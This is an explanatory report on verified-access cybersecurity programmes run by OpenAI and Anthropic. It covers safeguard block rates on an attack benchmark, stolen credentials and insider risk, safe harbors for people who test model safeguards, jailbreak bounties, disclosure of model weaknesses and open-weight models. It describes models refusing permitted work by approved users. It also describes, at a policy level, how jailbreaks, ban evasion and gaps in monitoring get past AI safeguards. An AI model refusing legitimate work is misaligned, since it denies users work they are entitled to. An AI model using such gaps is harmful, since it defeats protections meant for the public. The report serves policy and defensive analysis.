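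Anthropic created two programmes in April. The first, Project Glasswing, was the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and began with about 50 organisations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Anthropic as the first AI company to restrict a new model in this way. The second, the original CVP, relaxed the safeguards on less capable models for a wider group of security teams. Many users probably learned of it from an error message. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code to look for patterns in new settings of Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. The safeguards blocked the request and directed him to the CVP application form.

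On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing. It chose organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose control of, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Glasswing then had room for about 200 organisations, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

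The US government then became involved in deciding who could use these models. Its export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in mid-June. On June 26, it allowed Mythos 5 to return, but only for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would at first go only to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI objected to this becoming "the long-term default".

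OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers on August 10. Anthropic merged Glasswing and the CVP on October 6 and moved Glasswing's members into the new top tier.

The best evidence that restricted access helps defenders comes from Glasswing. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Of all these flaws, more than 33,000 have so far been rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic believes the true effect is at least five times larger, because it surveyed only some of the partners. Nobody has published a comparison with similar organisations using ordinary models, so it is unclear how many flaws the partners would have found anyway. The flaws also still have to be repaired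 after they are found, and two days after announcing the merger, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Daybreak and the CVP compared

The table gives the rules of OpenAI and Anthropic as of early December 2026.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's CVP |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | **Blue:** vulnerability triage, malware analysis, incident response, patch validation | **Defense Access:** much the same work, including checking whether flaws are real |
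| Offensive testing | **Red:** advanced authorised assessments and controlled vulnerability research | **Red Team Access:** penetration testing and exploit development |
| Most restricted level | GPT-6 Cyber, for Red organisations with a separate approval | **Specialized Access:** testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Individuals | Blue only, with rare exceptions | Defense Access only |
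| Users per organisation | Administrators choose them | No default limit for Defense, 75 for Red Team, 25 for Specialized |
| Newest general models | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol keep standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red | Every tier includes Mythos 5.2 |
| Starting setting | Off | Off for business and API accounts until an administrator assigns access; on for individual and Team plans |
| Sign-in | Hardware security keys for individuals since September | Phishing-resistant sign-in at the upper tiers now, and for Defense from December 15 |
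| Storage of prompts and outputs | Approval does not include zero data retention, which customers arrange separately | Required, unless the organisation has an exemption |
| Services for customers | No resale or access for outsiders; a separate partner programme covers products | Separate approval for each service or product |
| US government review | Not part of the published application process | Every application for Specialized Access |

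OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default. An administrator must first enable it for particular people or projects, and each user must then switch it on in the Codex app before making a request. Someone who only needs help with a spreadsheet can leave the normal safeguards in place, which limits the damage if the model misunderstands an instruction or reads a malicious file. The switch is much less useful against a thief who controls the account, because the thief can turn it on.

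GPT-6 Cyber has stricter conditions than the rest of Red. OpenAI approves each organisation for the model separately and checks its security. API requests must come from an approved network address, so a stolen key does not work from the thief's own computer.

The rules on customers affect penetration-testing firms most, because nearly all their work is for clients. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission, but forbids them to pass the access on to clients. Anthropic treats work for clients as a separate use, so a firm with Red Team Access still needs approval for a "managed service", in which its own staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Approval takes about another week. Anthropic has begun to accept applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model, but does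 not yet accept products that let customers write prompts.

Both companies are also trying to help defenders who have no direct access. On August 21 Anthropic began running Claude Security, its code-scanning service, on Mythos 5. Business customers receive a list of flaws in their own code, with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but cannot instruct Mythos directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can directly access and steer the model. The engineer in the dental example could use the service to find and repair a flaw without joining the CVP, but would still need a model that was allowed to make new test pictures to attack the patched copy.

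### Blocks and completed attacks at each Anthropic tier

When Anthropic introduced the new tiers, it tested them on *CyScenarioBench*, a set of tests from Irregular, the security company that also evaluated Astra. Its scenarios require a model to plan and carry out a campaign with several dependent steps, whereas many older tests use isolated tasks, such as exploiting one flaw.

According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards blocked the public model at the first prompt in every trial. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50 trials. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

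The results for Defense Access suggest that its safeguards still provide a lot of protection. They would probably stop a criminal who took over such an account and tried to run a whole intrusion, though they failed in four of 50 trials, which is a significant number. Someone who disguised each step might also do better than the test suggests. The trials do not measure how often Defense Access blocks legitimate work, because they consist of attacks that this tier does not permit.

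The safeguards at the Red Team tier blocked none of the test's 50 trials. With so few trials, the true blocking rate could still be as high as about 6%, but that would make little practical difference. The model failed 16 of the trials for reasons other than blocking, so better models will probably complete more of them even if Anthropic doesn't change the tier.

A classifier that blocked every realistic attack would also block the authorised penetration tests this tier is meant to allow, because the commands do not show whether the owner gave permission. The forbidden categories still apply, but an intruder can copy a customer database without destroying any data or stating a malicious purpose. Protection at this tier therefore depends largely on vetting to keep criminals out and monitoring to find those who get in.

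Monitoring is also harder at this level. Moving between machines inside a network was the strongest marker of a high risk score among Anthropic's banned accounts, but approved penetration testers do it routinely. Reviewers have to look for other evidence, such as a target that doesn't belong to any of the firm's clients. Anthropic asks an organisation's own red team to confirm that someone authorises each test, but reviewers can't use a general promise made at the time of application to check whether a particular target is authorised. If customers registered their targets before each test, software could compare that list with the systems in the session. Clients might object because the developer would learn which of them were about to be tested.

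### Stolen credentials and dishonest insiders

The more a developer trusts an account, the more a criminal gains by stealing it. The extortionists who used one victim's API key for about three weeks would have gained far more from a key with Red Team Access.

A seven-day limit on keys would have cut those three weeks to at most one, unless the thieves had also stolen the replacement. It would not have stopped the attackers who took full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic's rules about keys are inconsistent at the two upper tiers. The application checklist asks customers to replace keys every seven days, while the developer console's set-up instructions require them to turn keys off. The second rule is safer because a stolen key would not work.

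Limits on the number of users also reduce the risk. Suppose each user has a 0.5% chance per year that someone steals their access. If these thefts were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

for an organisation with *n* users. That is about 12% with 25 users and 31% with 75. Colleagues share networks and administrators, so real thefts are not independent, and one intrusion may expose the whole team. The figures still show why Anthropic allows fewer users at the tier with the most dangerous abilities.

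Hardware keys and network restrictions do little against an approved employee who decides to commit a crime. That employee has a genuine identity and perhaps a genuine contract, and may know which targets would look normal. Background checks help only if there is something to find, and some security specialists had no record before they committed crimes. The extortionist who claimed to collect bug bounties is a reminder that the same person can do legitimate work and commit crimes.

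Monitoring is therefore the main protection against insiders, but some customers are monitored less. An organisation that already has an exemption from Anthropic's storage rule for Fable or Mythos may use the CVP internally with zero data retention, which leaves Anthropic's reviewers no text to read. The CVP normally requires human review of flagged activity, which Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service, does not yet support. For now, Anthropic offers the CVP on Bedrock only to organisations with an exemption. Customer-controlled storage should reduce this gap in monitoring but not eliminate it.

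Supporters of verified access can reply that no security system removes the risk of insiders. Banks give trusted employees access to other people's money and rely on records, limits and supervision. The comparison supports verified access programmes but also suggests that exemptions from record-keeping should be rare at the upper tiers.

### Refusals after approval

Models still refuse some requests from approved users. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block permitted work at every tier while it refines them, and OpenAI says some safeguards remain even under Red.

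Some of these blocks result from settings rather than a judgment about the request. A user may be in the wrong workspace, or an administrator may not have assigned the access. On Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the user limit at the upper tiers, and if an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose their CVP access until it removes someone. These rules are reasonable protections, but a team may not discover a mistake until an emergency.

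OpenAI's system is also confusing because Blue's effect varies by model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On Astra, it does so only if the user belongs to an organisation that also has Red. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, it has no effect. An independent researcher with Blue may therefore get less help with a dual-use request after moving to a newer model. OpenAI's reasoning is consistent, since more capable models can do more damage, but the result may seem arbitrary to a researcher who passed the same identity check in both cases.

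Developers can reduce refusals quickly when they respond to complaints. The share of requests that OpenAI's specialised models complied with rose from 57.3% for the first model to 95.0% for the second, about three months later. However, OpenAI used its own set of requests, which may differ from users' work.

### Access lost in August 2026

Some users lost access altogether. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user wrote that they had held approved access for more than a month before a fault removed it. The user said OpenAI confirmed the fault and asked them to verify their identity again, but the new check found them ineligible. Support staff then told them they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. Another user reported the same problem, saying their access worked until August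 18 and disappeared the next day.

These reports come from the users themselves and do not establish how many people lost access or why the second check gave a different result. OpenAI may have had a good reason to reject someone it had previously approved, such as new information about the account. But if the first user's report is accurate, a technical fault triggered a new eligibility decision, and the user could not find out what had changed.

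Developers need to be able to withdraw access quickly. If an approved account starts attacking strangers, a long hearing before suspension would give the attacker more time. The developer could suspend access at once and still give the user a prompt review by someone who did not make the original decision. If the developer's own error makes a new check necessary, it would be fairer to keep the earlier approval in force during that check, unless there are signs of misuse.

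Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This works for a company that forgot to attach a certificate, but it is much less useful to applicants who do not know which part of their application failed.

### Individuals and organisations outside the United States

Independent researchers find many software flaws, but neither company lets them apply for its offensive testing tier. OpenAI launched its tier, Red, in August and described it as open to approved individuals as well as organisations. By the end of November it accepted applications only from organisations, though some individuals kept access as exceptions.

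The companies have practical reasons for the restriction. An organisation can manage an employee's devices, check their background and stop them if they misuse the model, while a person working alone has nobody to do this. Individuals can also do a lot at the lower tiers. Anthropic's Defense Access includes Mythos and allows bug bounty hunters to check whether a flaw is real.

The restriction still excludes some capable people. A consultant who works alone cannot meet Anthropic's requirement of two certified testers, even after 20 years in the profession, and would need one of the other credentials Anthropic accepts from firms. A larger company may qualify even if some of its testers have much less experience. Developers could instead let an established body, such as a professional association, vouch for individuals and supervise their work, but that body would have to accept some responsibility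 for them.

Location can also count against an applicant. Anthropic listed several considerations in its October guidance, including local law, the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to another use, and the risk that a government could compel access. A government that can order a local security firm to hand over its account would get the firm's access without being checked itself. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

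But hospitals and water companies in those countries also need protection, and criminals who attack them may already have other models. Foreign applicants for Specialized Access also face a review that involves the US government, so a European grid operator must satisfy another country's authorities before it can use the model to test its own systems. The June export controls showed how suddenly those authorities could change the rules.

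Access extends beyond the United States. Glasswing's June expansion included organisations in more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received Mythos. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more foreign organisations eligible. To judge whether similar applicants receive similar treatment, outsiders would need acceptance rates by country and by type of organisation.

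### Companies that choose which defenders prosper

A security firm with a better model can find flaws sooner and charge more for its work. If a developer approves one firm and rejects its competitor, it may decide which of them survives. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI nevertheless first gave access to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, and any gradual release gives the first users an advantage.

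Glasswing's first participants included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, which already had large security teams. Starting with software that hundreds of millions use makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people quickly, but it gives more help to the companies best able to manage without it.

The developers also compete with some of the firms they approve. Anthropic sells code scanning through Claude Security, and OpenAI's Daybreak includes a tool that scans code and prepares patches. A security company that sells a similar product may need a rival's permission to use that rival's best model. This is a conflict of interest even if both developers act in good faith. OpenAI says that buying its services does not guarantee access to Daybreak, which addresses the fear that large customers can buy access, but not the fear that a developer might favour its own products.

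Both developers have responded with funding and wider distribution. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for organisations that protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI's partner programme puts cyber models into security firms' products, so those firms' customers can benefit without applying to OpenAI. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security in August and began offering open-source projects free scans in October.

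These efforts should reach many defenders who would never qualify for an upper tier. But much of the help also makes defenders more dependent on the companies that choose them, because the fund pays in credits for Claude and OpenAI's commitment includes access to its own products. Small organisations may need people more than access to a model. In June, Anthropic described verifying flaws and releasing patches as the bottleneck, and a volunteer who maintains a project in the evenings cannot repair hundreds of flaws found by a scan. Anthropic's October programme for critical infrastructure includes engineers who work on site, which may help a small water company more than an approved account would.

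## Testing the safeguards: permission, legal protection and disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which security professionals may use their models to test other systems. They also have a lot of control over who tests the models' own safeguards, because a tester needs an account and usually has to break its terms of use.

### Why outsiders test safeguards

Developers test their safeguards before release, but they have a product to sell and a limited number of testers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that thousands of outsiders are willing to look for risks, far more than any company hires, and that their backgrounds are more varied. These outsiders also have no contract with the developer that might discourage them from publishing unfavorable findings.

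Testers are less independent when the developer picks them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that doubts remained about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

### Why a test can end in a suspension

An independent tester's prompts can look just like an abuser's, and a thorough tester makes many attempts, a pattern developers look for when they monitor accounts. As monitoring improves, developers may therefore ban more honest testers.

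*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but it describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Replacing suspended accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on payment cards and email addresses made it harder to open new ones. Southen co-wrote the paper, so this is partly a first-hand complaint.

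According to the paper, researchers responded by choosing milder subjects, sharing results only with close contacts, or studying models they could download and run themselves. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who already did such research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up before starting. It also cannot show how common suspensions were. But academics have a clear reason to be more cautious than criminals, because they may need the same account for all their other work, while a criminal can buy another.

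### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Software companies have offered security researchers such promises for years. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers extend them to research on anything a model's usage policy forbids, and that they make two separate commitments.

Under the legal commitment, the developer would not sue the researcher. It would treat the research as authorised under anti-hacking law, make no claim that the researcher had illegally bypassed a technical protection, and waive any terms of service that prohibit the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

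Under the technical commitment, a developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would also offer a research access programme with independent and timely review, hear appeals against suspensions, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly penalised. It could not restrict research on the grounds that the results might embarrass it.

In return, researchers would have to:

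- test only the systems that the developer has put in scope
- report weaknesses promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid disrupting services, destroying data or harming users
- stop if they come across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves. Under the proposal, a researcher would have to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. This also answers the objection that criminals would pose as researchers, because a fraudster who used a model's answers to rob someone and never reported the weakness could not meet the conditions.

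That answer works less well for suspensions, because a developer that sees an apparent attack has to act before it knows what the user will do with the results. Longpre and colleagues offer two solutions. In the first, universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance and give them API keys, and each organisation is responsible for any misuse of its keys. In the second, the developer can still suspend an account, but the researcher can appeal under published criteria, ideally to independent reviewers.

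The paper acknowledges that a developer could choose only friendly organisations as partners. A key that lets its holder attack safeguards without being suspended would also be worth stealing. An appeal avoids these problems, but the researcher may lose weeks of work waiting for a decision.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends much the same design, protecting people who can show they followed the rules from both lawsuits and suspensions. It points out that developers could promise this by contract without waiting for legislation.

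### What companies have promised since

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor in March 2024. Developers have adopted parts of it:

- OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues still found it unclear which activities this protected.
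- Anthropic's disclosure policy covers people who test its information systems for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, according to Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The company handles jailbreaks through separate bounty programmes.
- Google's reward programme accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack that the company defines, and Google sends complaints about forbidden content to other channels, as Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI*.
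- Meta protected only security research in 2024, at its sole discretion.
- Cohere, a Canadian developer, was the only one of seven companies to satisfy the safe harbor criterion fully in the 2024 comparison. Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbor.

The entries for Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney may be out of date. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it drew on the same 2024 comparison.

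OpenAI also runs a network of vetted outside testers. It commissions their work and chooses who does it, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Members have permission to do the work OpenAI commissions, but the network doesn't help researchers who want to investigate a subject OpenAI has not chosen.

In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes for other firms, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties pursue claims against them (HackerOne, 2026). The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests a model inside another firm's product may need permission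 from both the model's developer and that firm.

HackerOne sides with Longpre and colleagues on who judges good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree, and if they cannot, they should look to established practice. A company may not withdraw the protection retroactively after a disagreement.

The framework's main limitation is that it is optional. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor, for ordinary security research, by default in every new programme, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that alone does not mean it has adopted the AI safe harbor. Adopting it also does not change a programme's scope, so a company can display the badge and still exclude jailbreaks. HackerOne's announcement contains no specific promise about suspensions, although an exemption from the terms of service should remove one reason for them.

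### American law on good-faith research

A company that promises not to sue researchers can waive only its own claims. Three parts of US law and policy affect researchers' legal position with or without such a promise.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. It is uncertain how the Act applies to a jailbreak, because the tester has permission to use the model and breaks the rules only through what they ask. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are entitled to obtain information do not exceed their access merely by using it for an improper purpose. The ruling helps testers, but the case did not involve an AI model.

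Companies have described unwelcome testing as hacking. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to produce its evidence. OpenAI did not sue the newspaper for hacking, but a researcher with less money for lawyers might still take the accusation as a warning.

In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge "good-faith security research" under the Act. The policy defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way that avoids harm and mainly serves to improve security. Someone who checks whether a safeguard prevents a model from writing malware has a reasonable claim to be covered, and probably a stronger one than someone who studies whether a model encourages delusions. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer,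 told Johnson that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on this. The policy also does not stop a company from suing.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It could apply to someone testing a model's safeguards if a court treated those safeguards as such a measure. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and security researchers already have one. In 2023 a petitioner asked for another to allow research into bias in generative AI. Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged the office to extend the existing exemption to AI safety research.

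The government refused the request in October 2024. The Copyright Office accepted that the research mattered but concluded that an exemption would not help, because researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201. The refusal left the legal risk in place, but its reasoning supports the second half of the safe harbor proposal. If account bans are the main obstacle, researchers need a promise of protection from bans more than a change in copyright law. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

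Legislatures have so far done little to fill the gap. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten state bills on advanced AI it examined had a safe harbor for security research done with AI. One of them, in Michigan, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". A cautious developer might respond to that duty by blocking researchers whose work resembles an attack.

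The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to describe their adversarial testing to the authorities. This testing can be "internal and/or external", so a provider can comply without letting any independent researcher test its models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published recommendations on disclosure policies in 2022, and HackerOne used them in drafting its safe harbor for conventional security research.

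AI developers cannot authorise researchers to break the law. In some countries it is illegal to produce certain material, such as sexual images of children, even to test whether a model will produce it. Longpre and colleagues argue that governments would have to provide any protection for that work.

### Bounties for safeguard failures

The simplest way to get permission is to join a bug bounty program. Some developers now pay for reports of jailbreaks as well as software flaws.

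| Programme | What researchers look for | Entry | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |
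| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Ways past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | Reports through HackerOne | No figure announced at launch |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked AI agents, evasion of account bans and similar abuse, but not jailbreaks | Public | No figure announced at launch |

OpenAI doubled its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026, when it made the biology programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026). Even $50,000 may not be generous. If a researcher had a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 200 hours, the expected reward would be $5,000, or $25 an hour, and most people who tried would get nothing. Both companies may pay smaller sums for partial success, but they decide how much.

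Both programmes with published rewards concern biology. Criminals who break into networks or run scams are far more common than people trying to make biological weapons, but a single successful biological attack could kill many more people. Anthropic started accepting cyber jailbreaks only after the dispute over Fable 5 in June. Fable's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud unless it involves malware or another form of hacking. None of the four programmes advertises a reward for getting a model to help with fraud.

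OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March that excludes jailbreaks but is still relevant to ordinary crime. Researchers can report ways to evade suspensions, get around controls on automated use, or manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to judge whether an account is trustworthy. Banned scammers need these weaknesses in monitoring as much as they need a jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also solves the problem of suspensions for its participants. They get free access to a special version of the model with the current safeguards, which they may use only for authorised testing. Anthropic therefore knows that an attack on this version comes from a tester.

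Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. Anthropic's policy for conventional security flaws, by contrast, supports researchers' "right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities" and asks them to coordinate the timing. More secrecy may be justified for biology, since a description of one jailbreak could help someone find the next. But an agreement with no end date lets the company decide what the public learns about its failures.

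### Testing by the US and UK governments

Government testers get much more access than bounty hunters. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute both test Anthropic's models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave them:

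- prototypes of safeguards before release
- versions of the models with full protection, with some of it and with none
- descriptions of how the safeguards fit together, records of known weaknesses, and the detailed rules on forbidden requests
- the classifiers' scores, as the tests ran.

An ordinary researcher whose request fails often cannot tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter stopped it. A government tester with access to the filter's scores can see how close an attempt came to succeeding and adjust the next one. Testers can also use the unprotected versions to see how much harm the model could do if every safeguard failed. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers were in daily contact.

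Testers found a universal jailbreak that a narrow fix could not properly address, so Anthropic redesigned the affected part of its safeguards. The testers had inside information, so their discovery shows what a determined group could do after stealing the company's documents or recruiting an employee, but not that a criminal without that information would have found the same weakness.

In June 2026 Anthropic agreed to more testing, promising the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for their research. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finalised a framework, also voluntary, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. A developer can do well on a test of what its model can do and badly on a test of whether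 its safeguards hold.

Outsiders learn about much of this testing from the company being tested. For example, Anthropic reported CAISI's view that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the export controls on Fable 5, so the same department also employed the experts who assessed the repair. Combining the two roles could lead to better-informed decisions, but it gives developers reason to worry about what they show the testers.

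### Reporting a software flaw and reporting a model weakness

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker, waits about 90 days for a patch and then publishes the details. The wait gives the maker time to repair the flaw, and the deadline discourages it from ignoring the report. Publication does little harm to users who have installed the patch.

A developer can change the safeguards on its own service without waiting for anyone to install an update, but it may never be able to remove a weakness completely. Anthropic believes it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. The classifier it added after the Amazon report, for example, targets the reported method and does not rule out others. Ninety days after a report, a researcher may therefore find that the developer has blocked the published examples but not fixed the underlying problem.

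Researchers have not settled how long to wait in such cases. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of what it calls security vulnerabilities. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* defines these as clear and reproducible weaknesses that attackers could soon exploit and that have a feasible technical fix. They include universal jailbreaks and the most serious failures involving cyber or biological capabilities. Most other problems with a model's behaviour count as "behavioral flaws". The distinction is sensible, but requiring a feasible fix could exclude the most dangerous jailbreaks, which may be those that nobody knows how to fix. A researcher who finds a jailbreak with no known fix could tell the developer everything and the public only that the weakness exists, how serious it is and whether the developer has reduced it.

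### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Developers, researchers and governments also need to agree on which jailbreaks matter. After the export controls, Anthropic drafted a severity scale with other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
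- how easily a criminal could learn of it.

The total gives a provisional level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the provisional level, for instance when no repair is likely soon, but cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The Amazon finding would probably also score very low, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work.

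A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability, the last of the four points, while one that is already public gets full marks. Publishing a jailbreak therefore makes it more severe. This describes the risk accurately, but it could also become an argument against ever publishing. Anthropic also has an interest in low scores for its own models, so an independent body would be a better judge of disputed cases.

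The government's order in June showed what can happen without an agreed scale. It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who concluded that it demonstrated the ordinary work of finding, fixing and testing flaws. Warner, who has supported export restrictions in some circumstances, called for "clear rules and consistent standards", quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

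Because of the dispute, a researcher who reports a minor bypass now has to consider that a government might withdraw the model from everyone, including defenders. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, so it may pass on a report made privately to the company.

Going straight to the public also causes problems. Another researcher publicised a claimed bypass of Fable 5, which Anthropic disputed. According to Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek, the company found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available elsewhere. If the researcher had reported the claim privately first, Anthropic could have checked it before it became public. However, readers have only Anthropic's word for what its logs contain.

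### When several models share a weakness

Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies. When a flaw in conventional software affects several makers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can notify them all and arrange a common publication date. The AI researchers whom Longpre, Zhu and colleagues consulted in 2025 were often unaware of such organisations, or even of OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reporting channels.

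The team compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while MITRE's had 53. Most forms omitted some of the details a developer needs to reproduce a problem, such as the exact version of the model and whether the researcher reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. Recipients usually did not pass reports on, so a researcher who found a weakness affecting several companies had to fill in a different form for each one.

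The researchers built a common form, FLARE-AI, which can send one report to several developers and coordinators. They consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so the form shows only the questions relevant to the type of flaw. It requires six answers. Researchers can download the finished report and send it themselves. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that coordination centres could let organisations subscribe to reports by subject. Meta, for example, could receive every report about a particular version of Llama.

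A common form makes it easier to notify every affected developer, but they may still respond at different speeds. If one developer blocks a jailbreak in a week and another takes four months, publication after 90 days exposes the slower company's users. Waiting for the slowest company leaves everyone else uninformed and gives that company little reason to hurry. A coordinator can set one deadline and withhold the details that would let a reader repeat the attack. These measures help least when the weakness also affects an open-weight model, because its developer can't add a safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded.

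## Where a developer's monitoring does not reach: open-weight models

Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine has no account with the developer that trained it, so the developer cannot monitor their prompts or ban them. Classifiers, account reviews and verified access only work if the developer, or a host that cooperates with it, runs the model.

### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

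A company that has released a model's weights can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. The company can't recall the model, because users make and share copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the risk of misuse after such a release as "persistent and irreversible".

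Users can also remove the safeguards. A criminal with a private copy of the model has no reason to run a classifier alongside it, and AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

Legitimate users value the same freedom. They can keep confidential data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular job, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires access to the weights.

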